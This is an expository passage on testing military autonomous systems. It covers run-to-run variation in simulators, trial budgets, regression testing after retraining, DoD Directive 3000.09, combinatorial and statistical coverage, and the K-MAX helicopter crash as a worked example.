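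Repeatability also depends on the computer. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) tested a program that estimates a vehicle's position from laser scans. They replayed the same recorded drive 100 times on each of several processors under ordinary ROS 2. The error was the same every time on one desktop processor but varied noticeably on two server processors. On a small ARM chip, the program could not keep up and lost track of the position.

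A delay of a few milliseconds usually makes no important difference, but it matters near a performance boundary, the set of conditions at which a small change turns success into failure. Suppose an intruder is 900 metres from a pier and approaching at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 60 seconds. A patrol boat 1,000 metres from the pier, with a top speed of 17 metres per second, can get there in 58.8 seconds. With a tidal current of 0.5 metres per second running against the patrol boat and across the intruder's path, the patrol boat takes 60.6 seconds and arrives too late. If it had started 500 metres away, it would have arrived about 30 seconds before the intruder, with or without the current.

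AI agents can amplify small differences even without time pressure. Richard and colleagues point out that each output of an agent becomes the input to its next step, so testers cannot treat variation across those steps like variation in a single answer.

People who react to the system are the hardest part of a test to repeat. A sailor who plays the intruder learns from the first run how the patrol boats respond, and will probably try something else in the second. The test director can order the sailor to steer the same course again. But if the patrol boats now come from another side, a real intruder would turn away, while the sailor has to stay on course. A test of an autonomous system usually needs to repeat the opponent's way of reacting rather than the opponent's course. The same applies to teammates, including other machines, that adjust to what the system does.

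### How much simulated tests vary

Repeated runs of a test can differ even in a simulator, where the program controls the weather. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between repeated runs in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. Collisions and the load on the computer contributed most. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examined several simulated test set-ups and, according to Valle and colleagues, found that rerunning the tests could change how many failures the testers detected.

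The most detailed figures for CARLA come from Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran 220 short scenarios ten times each with the same driving software. In 96 of the scenarios (43.6 per cent), the number of safety violations differed between runs. One of the most variable scenarios gave six different outcomes in ten runs. In some runs, a car in the next lane accelerated ahead and cut in, causing a severe collision that stopped the test vehicle. In others, the car was slightly further back when it cut in, and the test vehicle recovered from a lighter collision and finished the route.

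A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts towards the 43.6 per cent, even though the car fails every time, so the share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail may be lower. CARLA also has a known fault in its collision detection, so some of the variation may come from the test oracle rather than the driving.

Osikowicz and colleagues also compare two runs by scoring the similarity of each pair of matching observations and commands, then multiplying all the scores together. In CARLA the product fell below 10 per cent after 12 simulated seconds, which sounds worse than it is. At 20 steps a second, with one observation and one command per step, the product has 480 factors, so an average similarity of 99.5 per cent is enough to bring it down to 9 per cent.

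In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied. The scenarios and driving software were different, so the results don't show which simulator is more repeatable, but they do show that simulated driving need not vary much. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three observations. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that the variation mostly starts when the simulator sets up the scene, which would make much of it fixable.

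All 220 scenarios differed in some detail between runs, but 124 produced the same violations in all ten runs. So whether a test is repeatable depends on what the tester measures.

Huai and colleagues instead started from failures. Eight automatic test generators produced 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, and the car collided in 658 of them. The team reran each of these 658 scenarios nine times. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471 (72 per cent) recurred in all nine. These figures probably overstate how repeatable collisions are, because a scenario that crashes one time in ten entered the sample only if it happened to crash on the first run. The sample therefore contains too few occasional failures.

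### Seeds, schedulers and replay

Some variation in a simulator is deliberate. A simulated laser scanner may drop points at random, as a real one does, and simulated drivers may choose their moves by chance. The program draws its random numbers from a sequence fixed by a starting value, the seed, so a tester who reuses the seed gets the same dropped points and the same choices. But the seed does not affect the order in which programs exchange messages.

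Sagmeister and colleagues fix that order by putting all the programs into a single process, running them one at a time, and advancing the simulated clock only when every program has finished its current work. They tested this 100 times on each of six processors, using a synthetic network of programs with random pauses of up to 20 milliseconds. All 600 runs ended in exactly the same state.

Those 600 runs are good evidence that the scheduler works, but 600 identical runs would count as only one test of a robot. A fixed schedule can also hide a real fault. The position-estimating program that failed on the ARM chip gave the same results under the scheduler on every processor tested, because the simulated clock waits for slow computers, which a moving vehicle can't do. Sagmeister and colleagues provide a way to add artificial delays, which a tester can use to reproduce the effect of a slow computer.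 They intend the scheduler for research, debugging and routine software checks, not for use aboard a robot.

Huang and colleagues fix the timing in another way. Each program reads its inputs at a set time and releases its output after a set delay, even if it finishes early. In their example, the detector starts on an image at 30 milliseconds and releases its result at 55, and the result reaches the planner at 59. The planner's command at 60 therefore uses that image in every run. They prove that the application then has only one behaviour for given inputs, provided that each program is deterministic. AUTOSAR, a standard for car software, already uses the same rule. In a vehicle, this would remove one source of variation in the field as well as in testing. However, each program would have to hold its output until the set time, and each delay would have to be long enough for the slowest computation.

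Replay requires fewer resources. Huai and colleagues record the messages that Apollo's modules exchange during a simulated drive, work out which ones the planner had when it made each decision, and feed those to the planner alone. This reproduced the faulty plans behind all 658 collisions every time. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* (2019), propose something similar for the British test ranges run by their company, QinetiQ. Engineers would capture data from live aircraft and reuse it in regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether what worked before still works.

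Recorded traffic does not react, however, so once a repaired planner chooses a different path, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the other vehicles would have done. Huai and colleagues treat the repair as successful if the planner no longer produces the faulty plan, but the new plan could contain a different mistake. Checking the new plan requires a simulator in which the other vehicles respond, which reintroduces the variation.

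Testers also cannot rely on replaying only the last few seconds before a failure. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call a driving program determinate if, whenever it passes a manoeuvre from the starting point, it also passes from every point along the way. Without this property, a car that overtakes safely from the beginning may fail if the test starts it halfway through. The researchers tested eight open autopilots, and most lacked this property or a related one.

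### How to spend sixty runs

Most live trials have a fixed budget, so each repeat leaves one fewer run for testing a new condition. Suppose a team has the budget for 60 runs and wants to know how often a patrol boat stops an intruder across its operating envelope. The team draws *m* conditions at random from the envelope and tests each one *n* times.

Each condition has its own true success rate. Let *B* be the variance of those rates between conditions, and *W* the average variance between repeats of the same condition. The average result in one condition can differ from the overall rate because the condition is unusually easy or hard, which contributes *B*, and because the repeats scatter, which contributes *W*/*n*. Averaging over *m* independent conditions divides both by *m*:

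Var = *B*/*m* + *W*/(*mn*)

If *B* = 0.04 and *W* = 0.10, pass-or-fail results would fit a boat that succeeds about 83 per cent of the time. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Design | *B*/*m* | *W*/(*mn*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 conditions, 10 runs each | 0.0067 | 0.0017 | 0.091 |
| 30 conditions, 2 runs each | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.055 |
| 60 conditions, 1 run each | 0.0007 | 0.0017 | 0.048 |

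The *W* term is the same in every row because the total number of runs is the same. Adding a run in a new condition reduces *W* as much as repeating an old one does, and it also reduces the *B* term. Running sixty conditions once each is therefore the best choice for estimating the overall rate.

But sixty single runs cannot separate *W* from *B*. If the boat fails in its one run in fog, the team doesn't know whether it always fails in fog or fails there one time in ten. Failing every time would justify keeping the boat in port on foggy days, but if it fails one time in ten, sending a second boat might be enough. Running 30 conditions twice gives some of this information and reduces precision only slightly. With these values of *B* and *W*, about 6 of the 30 pairs should contain one success and one failure. If 15 do, the system is much less repeatable than the team assumed.

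Repeats are more useful in two situations. The first is when the contract names six conditions and the team only has to report on those. *B* then no longer contributes to the standard error, which is 0.041 with ten runs of each condition. The second is when changing conditions is slow. If each new condition takes as long to set up as ten runs, about five repeats per condition give the most precise estimate for a given amount of time.

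The formula also assumes independent runs. Ten runs on one afternoon share the same weather and the same increasingly experienced opponent, so they provide less information than ten runs on different days. A team comparing two versions of the software should alternate them. If it tries the old version in the first week and the new one in the second, it cannot separate the effect of the software from what the opponent learned in between.

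### Guarding a harbour

Port protection combines all these sources of variation. For example, four uncrewed boats might patrol a harbour mouth. Their radar has to pick out a small craft among clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves and buoys. Software then has to classify the craft, perhaps from camera images, as a ferry, a fishing boat or something unknown. The boats exchange messages to decide which one will investigate. That boat approaches the craft while keeping clear of civilian traffic, and the others spread out to cover the gap.

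Suppose that in the second run a wave hides the intruder from one sweep of the radar. The boats detect it a few seconds later, when a different boat is nearest. That boat goes instead, which leaves a gap in a different part of the patrol, and the sailor playing the intruder heads for the gap. Judged by the boats' tracks, the two runs would be completely different. They might still agree closely on what the harbour's commander cares about, such as whether a patrol boat reached the intruder before it crossed a given line. Testers need to choose that measure before the trial. They also need to record detections and messages so that they can explain the runs that fail.

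The US Navy has demonstrated the main parts of this mission. The Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014) reported that uncrewed boats operated as a swarm on the James River in Virginia over two weeks that August. Their software, CARACaS, came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), according to JPL's *Autonomy and Situational Awareness for UMS*. The boats practised escorting naval vessels and intercepting potential enemy ships.

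A second demonstration in 2016 was closer to port protection. Inside Defense reports that four boats patrolled and defended a harbour-sized area of the lower Chesapeake Bay between 6 September and 3 October. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* describes how the boats decided among themselves which of them would respond when an unknown vessel entered. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, some boats trailed the vessel while others continued the patrol, and they sent status reports to a human supervisor.

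JPL's *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016) says that the boats carried out their tasks "safely and efficiently" and worked out for themselves which tasks were needed. Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues (2017), the engineers who developed the new software, describe its performance in a conference paper. As with the X-47B's contacts with the drogue, calculating a success rate requires knowing how many intrusions the testers staged, how many the boats detected, how many they reached in time, and how often they chased a harmless vessel.

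The 2014 and 2016 events cannot serve as repeats of each other because the Navy changed the place, the mission and the software between them. The Office of Naval Research described the progress as a list of new abilities, including sharing out tasks and classifying vessels from images. That list doesn't show how often each ability works. Even within the four-week 2016 event, each combination of tide and time of day would have occurred only about twice.

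A team planning a performance trial could make the intruder more repeatable in several ways, each with a drawback. A scripted course is easy to repeat but becomes unrealistic once the patrol boats do something new. A crew free to choose its own moves is realistic, but it learns from one run to the next. Using a fresh crew for each run removes most of that learning, if the team can find enough crews. A computer-controlled intruder that follows fixed rules can react to the patrol boats in the same way every time, and the team can erase its memory between runs. However, somebody has to show that real intruders behave as those rules assume. The sensible plan is to run the computer-controlled intruder through many conditions in simulation, and to save the live runs for human intruders and for checking the simulator.

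### Trials with human crews never repeated exactly either

A naval officer could object that requiring repeatable tests holds machines to a higher standard than sailors, since navies learned enough from unrepeatable trials of crewed boats to buy them.

Much of this is right. The repeatability premise allows some variation between runs, as long as the variation stays about the same in use, and the variance formula works for crews as well as for software. Richard and colleagues list a well-characterised run-to-run variance among the narrower claims that testers may still be able to support for AI agents, if the methods mature. Software even has an advantage in repeatability, because engineers can restart it, reuse a seed or replay a decision, whereas a crew remembers earlier runs.

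The objection is weaker when applied to how results vary between runs. A trained crew that stops an intruder nine times out of ten will seldom do something bizarre on the tenth. An officer watching the crew, like a flight examiner, knows roughly how people vary, but testers don't know how a new autonomous system varies. A late message might delay it by a second or make it follow a ferry out to sea, and five good runs give little indication of which. This is a reason to repeat tests more times and record them better, though it should matter less as testers gain experience with a particular system.

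The formula cannot handle scatter that changes during the trial. Figueiredo and colleagues warn that repeating a test on an adaptive system may give a different result every time, because the system may have learned from the test. Erasing that learning between runs restores repeatability, but the results then describe only a newly delivered system.

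## Systems that change after they are tested

A test result describes one version of a system under one set of conditions. Anyone who relies on it later assumes that the version in use is the same, or differs only in ways that don't matter. For the army truck, the differences came mostly from wear and spare parts. An autonomous system can change much more, because engineers can replace its decision software without changing the vehicle, and some systems change that software as they run.

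### Four kinds of change

When a software update changes code that engineers wrote, they can compare the old and new versions line by line. Earlier test results may still hold for functions the change doesn't affect, but they can be badly out of date for the functions it does. NASA's first refuelling controller made two captures in six attempts, and a later version made 18 in 18. Pooling these results gives 20 out of 24, or 83 per cent, which isn't an accurate success rate for either version.

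Retraining a model can change only its numerical weights and leave the code as it was. If engineers retrain a patrol boat's image classifier because a new ferry has entered service, a comparison of the two versions will show millions of slightly different numbers, but nobody can tell from them how the classifier will now label a fishing boat at dusk. Nor does an unchanged score on the old test images show that the classifier will behave as it did before. The Department of Defense describes a vision component that might stop a vehicle whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. A version that relied on shape and one that relied on colour could score the same on ordinary stop signs but behave very differently behind a red van.

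Some systems change in service without a new release. In the department's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and its decision software adapts to avoid brown surfaces. People may not notice the change until a mission has to cross other brown ground. The department says that such learning is not yet widespread, and that test results for a system that learns this way describe it only at the time of the test. Stored memory can have the same effect even when the weights stay fixed. Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent that retains information is a different test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. An agent that has recorded a coastal radar as unreliable may stop using it, in which case last month's trial no longer shows where the agent gets its information.

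A new mission or tactic moves the conditions *c* outside the tested envelope without changing the system *s*. The department's example is the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which engineers built to destroy fixed targets such as buildings. Operators later developed techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. They could supply much of the new skill themselves because the bomb steers towards laser light reflected from the target. An autonomous vehicle designed for American roads and sent to Britain has no driver who can adapt to keeping left. The department expects that testers will have to prove such adaptations.

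### How one correction spreads

A learned component uses many of the same weights for different inputs, so correcting its response to one thing can alter its response to others. A toy version of the vehicle and the branches shows how. Suppose the vehicle scores the ground ahead as

risk = *a* × brownness + *b* × unevenness

where both readings run from 0 to 1, and it refuses any ground that scores 0.5 or more. At first *a* and *b* are both 0.2. The branches have the highest reading on both scales, so they score 0.4, and the vehicle drives on and gets stuck. Its learning rule now has to raise the score for branches to 1. A common rule, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its reading. The readings were equal, so *a* and *b* both rise to 0.5. A smooth dirt track, with a brownness of 1 and an unevenness of 0.1, used to score 0.22. It now scores 0.55, and the vehicle refuses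 to use it. The one bad experience contained nothing to show whether colour or unevenness was to blame.

A small change in ordinary code can also cause failures in another part of the system. If an engineer edits one line of the camera software and the images come out slightly brighter, every input to the network shifts. The weights still fit the old images, so failures may appear in obstacle avoidance.

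A system drifts when its performance gradually moves away from what the mission needs. Suppose a boat that learns in service becomes 0.2 percentage points worse each day at detecting small craft in fog. Comparing each day with the previous one would not reveal the decline, but after 60 days it would total 12 points.

Catastrophic forgetting is more drastic because later learning replaces nearly everything the component learned in its initial training. If a patrol boat meets a thousand harmless vessels and no intruders, a rule that classifies every vessel as harmless would be right every time, so nothing in that experience preserves the weights that recognise an intruder. The Department of Defense warns that a component can forget its training for rare but highly important situations in this way when everyday use doesn't cover the full range. Engineers can reduce the loss by mixing old training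 examples with the new ones.

### Regression testing as a procedure

After retraining the patrol boats' classifier, a team might carry out regression testing in five steps:

1. Identify the change. The team records which code, weights, training data and settings differ from the tested version. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that teams use to generate or test software. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.
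2. Trace the affected functions. The classifier's labels go to the software that assigns boats to unknown vessels, the software that sets how close a boat may approach, and the supervisor's screen. The behaviour of all three may have changed, although nobody edited them.
3. Choose the tests to rerun. These include tests of the classifier and of everything that uses its labels, every scenario that has failed before, and a fixed set of safety tests. The team adds a random sample of the remaining tests in case the tracing missed something.
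4. Compare the results with a stored baseline, which holds the result of each earlier test and the version that produced it.
5. Decide whether each group of old results still counts in full, counts for less, or no longer counts.

In step four, the team must compare the two versions scenario by scenario. Suppose the old version passed 184 of 200 simulated scenarios and the new one passes 186. Fourteen scenarios may have gone from fail to pass and 12 from pass to fail. If most of the 12 involve fishing boats at dusk, the team has found a new weakness that the totals don't show. It should rerun those 12 several times with each version, because some results will have changed through ordinary run-to-run variation. The team must also keep the same baseline through a series of changes, because comparing each version only with the one before would miss drift.

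The Department of Defense recommends code isolation to reduce retesting. Developers keep safety-critical software, such as flight control, separate from the rest, so that a change to non-critical software needs only limited tests. Isolation can stop a crash in one program from crashing another, but it doesn't stop wrong information from passing between them. For example, if a boat's isolated collision-avoidance software relies on a classifier's labels, retraining the classifier can change how the boat avoids collisions.

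The procedure fails at the first step for a system that learns in service, because nobody has issued a version to compare. The team can save a copy of the weights and memory at set intervals and treat each copy as a release. The results for each copy then describe the system as it was when the team saved that copy.

### What an old trial is worth

Between counting old trials in full and throwing them away, a team can count each one as a fraction *w* of a new trial. If the old version succeeded *k*₀ times in *n*₀ trials and the new version *k*₁ times in *n*₁, the combined success rate is

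(*k*₁ + *wk*₀) / (*n*₁ + *wn*₀)

Statisticians call a form of this method a power prior. Suppose the patrol boats stopped 54 of 60 intruders with the old software and 7 of 10 with the new. The standard errors below are calculated as if the weighted total were a number of ordinary trials.

| *w* | Weighted successes | Weighted trials | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 70 | 87% | 4 points |
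| 0.5 | 34 | 40 | 85% | 6 points |
| 0.2 | 17.8 | 22 | 81% | 8 points |
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 70% | 14 points |

The team must use its judgement to set *w*, based on how much the change affected and how well the team could trace it. It should choose *w* before seeing the new results, so that it cannot pick the value that gives the answer it wants. It can also report the value of *w* at which the verdict would change. If the navy requires an estimated success rate of 80 per cent, these results meet the requirement whenever *w* is at least one sixth. An official who thinks an old trial is worth less than that should ask for more new trials.

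A single *w* for the whole system is often too crude. If nobody touched the radar, old trials of its range might keep a weight of 1, while trials of the classifier at dusk might get a weight of 0. The new results can also cast doubt on the weight chosen. If the true success rate were still 90 per cent, seven or fewer successes in ten would happen about 7 per cent of the time, so the gap here is a warning but could be due to chance.

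Frequent updates limit how much evidence a programme can accumulate. Suppose each new version gets ten trials and every update multiplies the weight of all earlier trials by 0.8. The weighted total then approaches 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 trials but never exceeds it.

DARPA's X-62A trials show how quickly software can change during flight testing. The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that can fly under the control of machine-learning software, with safety pilots aboard. In April 2024 DARPA reported that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight. If the software changed before every flight, and each change multiplied the weight given to all earlier flights by 0.8, the 21 flights would count as about five flights of the final version.

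Because the software changed during the trials, the number of flights is a poor measure of the evidence for the last version flown. This is not a criticism of the trials, which were developmental. The number of changed lines is also only a rough guide to how much the system changed. A thousand changed lines might only rename variables, while retraining could change how the aircraft fights without changing any code.

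### What the Pentagon requires after a change

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets rules for weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which should engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not explicitly apply to autonomous systems without weapons, such as a cargo truck, but the department recommends the same principles for them.

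Under the directive's 2023 text, any change after a weapon's initial operational testing must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and must look for new operating states. A patrol boat's states might be patrolling, following another vessel and intercepting it. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the table of which states can follow which may require a new operational test of the whole system. For example, an update that let the boat go straight from patrolling to intercepting would add no state but would change the table. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how these two rules apply.

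The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or operational environment that call for more testing. This provision is sensible because it applies even when nobody has edited the software. The directive is less well suited to systems that learn while in use. For example, a boat might gradually intercept more fishing vessels while its list of states and the table connecting them stay the same. A political declaration on military AI, which the department summarises, addresses this case more directly by calling for leaders to check, by monitoring or other means, that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features.

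The directive was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and is due for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this schedule as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

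### Test and evaluation as a continuum

Traditionally, a system goes through early research, the manufacturer's tests, developmental testing, operational testing and any follow-on tests, with each stage mainly supporting a formal decision. The Department of Defense wants to replace this sequence with what it calls test and evaluation as a continuum, in which the stages would overlap and share data. Testing would begin with the first prototypes, continue after fielding and inform decisions throughout.

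This is partly because software can change faster than live trials can test it. If a live trial takes four weeks and developers release software every week, the tested version is four releases old when the trial ends. The department expects some systems to receive updates weekly or daily. Under a continuum, each release might go through automated tests and simulation within hours, then a check on real hardware. Larger changes might also go through live trials. Monitoring fielded systems would supply new scenarios for the next round of tests. The department also argues that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many high-consequence failures are too rare to appear in a trial.

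The people using the system will therefore be the first to encounter some of these failures. Monitoring also covers only the conditions that arise during missions, so a year without an intruder provides little evidence of whether the system can intercept one. The department acknowledges a conflict between the speed and the quality of testing, and says that current policy does not always support continuous testing. It recommends a single test team, but also expects independent testers to keep their conclusions credible. That will be harder after they have spent months helping developers fix the system they must judge.

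The Pentagon has already promised testing of this kind for AI agents. Richard and colleagues cite Agent Network, launched in June 2026, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. In the announcement, the Pentagon committed to rigorous testing throughout development and fielding. For systems that change in service, Richard and colleagues propose re-baselining, which means measuring the fielded system again and using the new results as the reference. They also propose giving evidence an expiry date. Re-baselining keeps the evidence current, but if testers discard the original baseline, they can come to accept a slow decline as normal.

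### Would frozen software solve the problem?

A simpler remedy would be to test the software thoroughly, then forbid updates, retraining and learning in service. Much of this is sound. Freezing the software between releases lets testers tie their results to a specific version, and the software can still improve from one release to the next. Vehicles can send their data to engineers, who retrain the model, test it and release it to the whole fleet. This replaces learning in service with ordinary retraining, though improvements arrive later. For a cargo vehicle on a few familiar routes, the delay may hardly matter.

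A permanent freeze is harder to defend, because the conditions in which a system is used can change even if its software does not. The department gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for a low-intensity conflict. If it is sent to a war in which the enemy jams GPS, the old test results will be a poor guide to its performance, even if its code is identical to the tested version. Frozen software also keeps its known faults and gives an opponent time to learn how it behaves. The 2023 directive instead requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data.

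The freeze would also have to include everything the software reads. An AI agent with fixed code and weights can still accumulate memory, so the team would have to erase that memory before each mission or test the agent with the memory it will carry. Maps and camera settings would also have to match those used in testing. A scratched lens or an edit to the camera software can change the input to a frozen network.

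## Complete coverage, and autonomous cargo transport

Even a system that never changes will meet conditions that its testers did not try. The coverage premise is that results at the tested points also hold for those conditions. A programme manager who would rather not rely on that premise could ask for complete testing instead. But engineers use "complete" in at least four senses, and a programme can achieve one while failing badly at another.

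### Four meanings of a complete test

Suppose an uncrewed helicopter carries supplies to soldiers in the field and chooses its own landing spot. Its testers might call their work complete for any of these reasons:

| What is complete | What the testers have done | What they may still have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Tested every requirement in the contract | Power lines, if the contract mentions only boxes and slopes |
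| Code | Run every line of the software at least once | A rule that the programmers never wrote |
| Combinations | Tried every combination of the conditions on their list | A condition that is not on the list |
| Conditions | Listed everything that can affect a landing | Any fault at all, because they have only made a list |

Success in one row doesn't guarantee success in another. Testers could try every combination of wind, slope and vegetation without ever running the code that handles a failed GPS receiver, or testing a requirement that soldiers can learn to order a flight in 15 minutes.

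The Department of Defense warns that code coverage, the share of the software that a test executes, does not necessarily indicate how adequately the whole system has been tested. Suppose the software rejects any landing spot with an object taller than 11 inches (28 centimetres). One approach to a crate and one to bare ground would run both branches of that rule, but neither would show what happens if a thin wire reflects too little laser light for the sensor to register. Code coverage is even less informative for a typical neural network, which performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph can run all of its code.

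Exhaustive testing, as Tate and Sparrow (2018) use the term in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, means listing every relevant condition and trying every combination. They write that this gives very high confidence and is possible for some simple systems. Even then, running each combination once is enough only if repeating a run would give the same result.

### Counting the conditions at a landing site

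It is easy to list 20 factors that could affect a helicopter landing on unprepared ground:

- wind speed, wind direction, gusts, temperature, visibility and light
- altitude, slope, roughness, dust, wires, and the height and density of the vegetation
- people, vehicles and animals
- the weight of the load, and whether it hangs beneath the aircraft
- GPS jamming and enemy fire

If each of the 20 factors has only two settings, such as calm or windy, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A team making ten landings a day would need 287 years to try them all. With four settings per factor, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The Department of Defense gives a similar range for autonomous systems, from billions to trillions.

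Simulation makes testing faster, but not fast enough to cover the four-setting list. If a simulated landing takes one minute and the team has 10,000 computers, the two-setting list takes under two hours and the four-setting list takes about 209 years. Each further factor multiplies the four-setting time by four.

These counts overstate the number of distinct cases, because many combinations hardly differ in their effect on the aircraft, but they also leave out differences in distance and timing. The Department of Defense points out that these are in effect different inputs. A vehicle that drives onto the landing site when the helicopter is 200 feet up poses a different problem from one that arrives when the helicopter is 10 feet up, though both count as "vehicle present".

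So nobody can test every case. A small selection can still be adequate, since a few dozen points were enough to clear the jet for flutter. How good a selection is depends on how the testers choose it and on what allows them to reason from it to the untested cases.

### Covering every pair in eight runs

Combinatorial testing requires every combination of settings for any two factors to appear in at least one run, rather than every combination of all 20 factors. The four-trial plan for a sensor's range, light and target motion did this for three factors. Twenty factors make 190 pairs, each with four combinations of settings, so a plan has to include 760 combinations, and eight runs are enough to cover them.

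To build such a plan, a tester calls one setting of each factor easy and the other hard. Run 1 uses the easy setting for every factor. Each factor then takes its hard setting in exactly four of the remaining seven runs, and no two factors get the same four runs. There are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven, which is more than the 20 needed.

Any two factors are both easy in run 1. They are both hard in at least one of the other seven runs, because two sets of four runs cannot fit into seven without overlapping. Since the two sets differ, each factor is also hard in some run where the other is easy. Seven runs in total would be too few, because they can cover every pair for at most 15 factors.

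Engineers use these plans in the expectation that most software faults depend on one setting or on two together. The plans can easily miss a failure that needs three. Here are three of the 20 factors in a valid eight-run plan:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Load swinging beneath | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Operator slow to react | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |

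Each pair of these occurs together twice, but all three never occur together. The combination of all three brought down a K-MAX, a logging helicopter that Lockheed Martin had converted to fly without a crew and that US Marines used to carry supplies in Afghanistan. It crashed on 5 June 2013 while delivering food to an outpost. A Marine spokesman said it was flying to a predetermined location without a pilot's input, according to KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013).

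Lamoth (2014), in *Why pilots couldn't stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing*, describes the military investigation of the crash. The operators expected a headwind of 15 miles per hour, but the helicopter met a tailwind. A 2,000-pound load in a net beneath it began to swing more and more widely. The investigators concluded that the operators could have prevented the crash by intervening sooner, and that people near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report.

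A plan that covered every combination of three factors would have included this case, but it would need more runs and could still miss a failure that depends on four factors. Eight runs also leave most pairs with only one or two trials, too few to reveal a fault that appears one time in ten. If the testers use only wind speeds of 5 and 25 knots, they learn nothing directly about how the system performs at 15.

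### How many successes are enough

Testers can instead draw missions at random from the expected conditions of use and count how many succeed. If the system succeeds on each mission with probability *R*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. A long unbroken run of successes is therefore evidence against low reliability. To claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, the team needs enough successes that a system at or below *R* would produce such a run with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*:

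*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

The formula gives 298.1 for a reliability of 99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the team needs 299 trials without a failure. It needs 2,995 for a reliability of 99.9 per cent. One failure raises the requirement for 99 per cent to 473 trials.

The formula does not include the number of factors, so the team needs 299 successes whether five factors affect a landing or 500, and whether performance changes smoothly or abruptly between conditions. This makes random sampling attractive for autonomous systems, but the result holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the conditions are sampled in the proportions in which they occur in actual use.

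These requirements are hard to meet. If a team makes its 299 flights to only 20 landing sites, it has tested only 20 examples of terrain. Even if the aircraft can land at all 20, the team can claim only that it can land at about 86 per cent of sites. Results from flights in good weather also apply only to good weather.

Random sampling also provides little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose one mission in a thousand involves a cable across the landing site, and the aircraft always hits it. There is a 74 per cent chance that 299 random missions will include no cable. The claim of 99 per cent reliability would still be correct, because cables would cause a failure on only 0.1 per cent of missions. It would stop being correct once an enemy noticed the problem and began stringing cables across landing sites.

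*Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) reports the same difficulty with self-driving cars, based on a literature review and talks with practitioners. Millions of kilometres of driving could support a statistical claim about safety, but they would cost too much and could still miss rare failures. Under the formula, cars must drive about 3 million kilometres without a serious failure to rule out a rate above one per million kilometres at 95 per cent confidence.

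### What the K-MAX record supports

The K-MAX is one of the few autonomous military aircraft that have flown enough missions to make the formula worth applying. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2013) reports over 1,300 missions before the June crash and describes that period as trouble-free. Taken at face value, 1,300 successes support a reliability of at least 99.77 per cent, or no more than about one crash in 430 missions.

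The helicopters kept flying until 2014. Defense One's *Marines' trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home* (2014) reports more than 1,950 sorties and 4.5 million pounds of cargo. One crash in 1,950 sorties supports a reliability claim of 99.76 per cent. That is about the same as the day before the accident, because the further flights almost offset the crash. Yet the Marines learned something important from the accident about tailwinds and hanging loads, which the percentage does not show.

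The number of missions is also uncertain. Defense One's total is for the two helicopters that returned, one of which may have been the replacement for the aircraft that crashed, so it may leave out some earlier flights. Lockheed Martin (2014) claims "thousands" of delivery missions. If the company counted each delivery on a flight with several stops as a separate mission, the crash rate per mission would be lower for the same amount of flying.

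More importantly, these missions were not a random sample of cargo deliveries. People chose where the K-MAX flew, so its record is not evidence of how well a machine chooses a landing site. Most of what it did was automation under the definitions used for military testing. The Marines could also ground it when they disliked the conditions. The record is good evidence about further flights of the same kind in the same part of Afghanistan.

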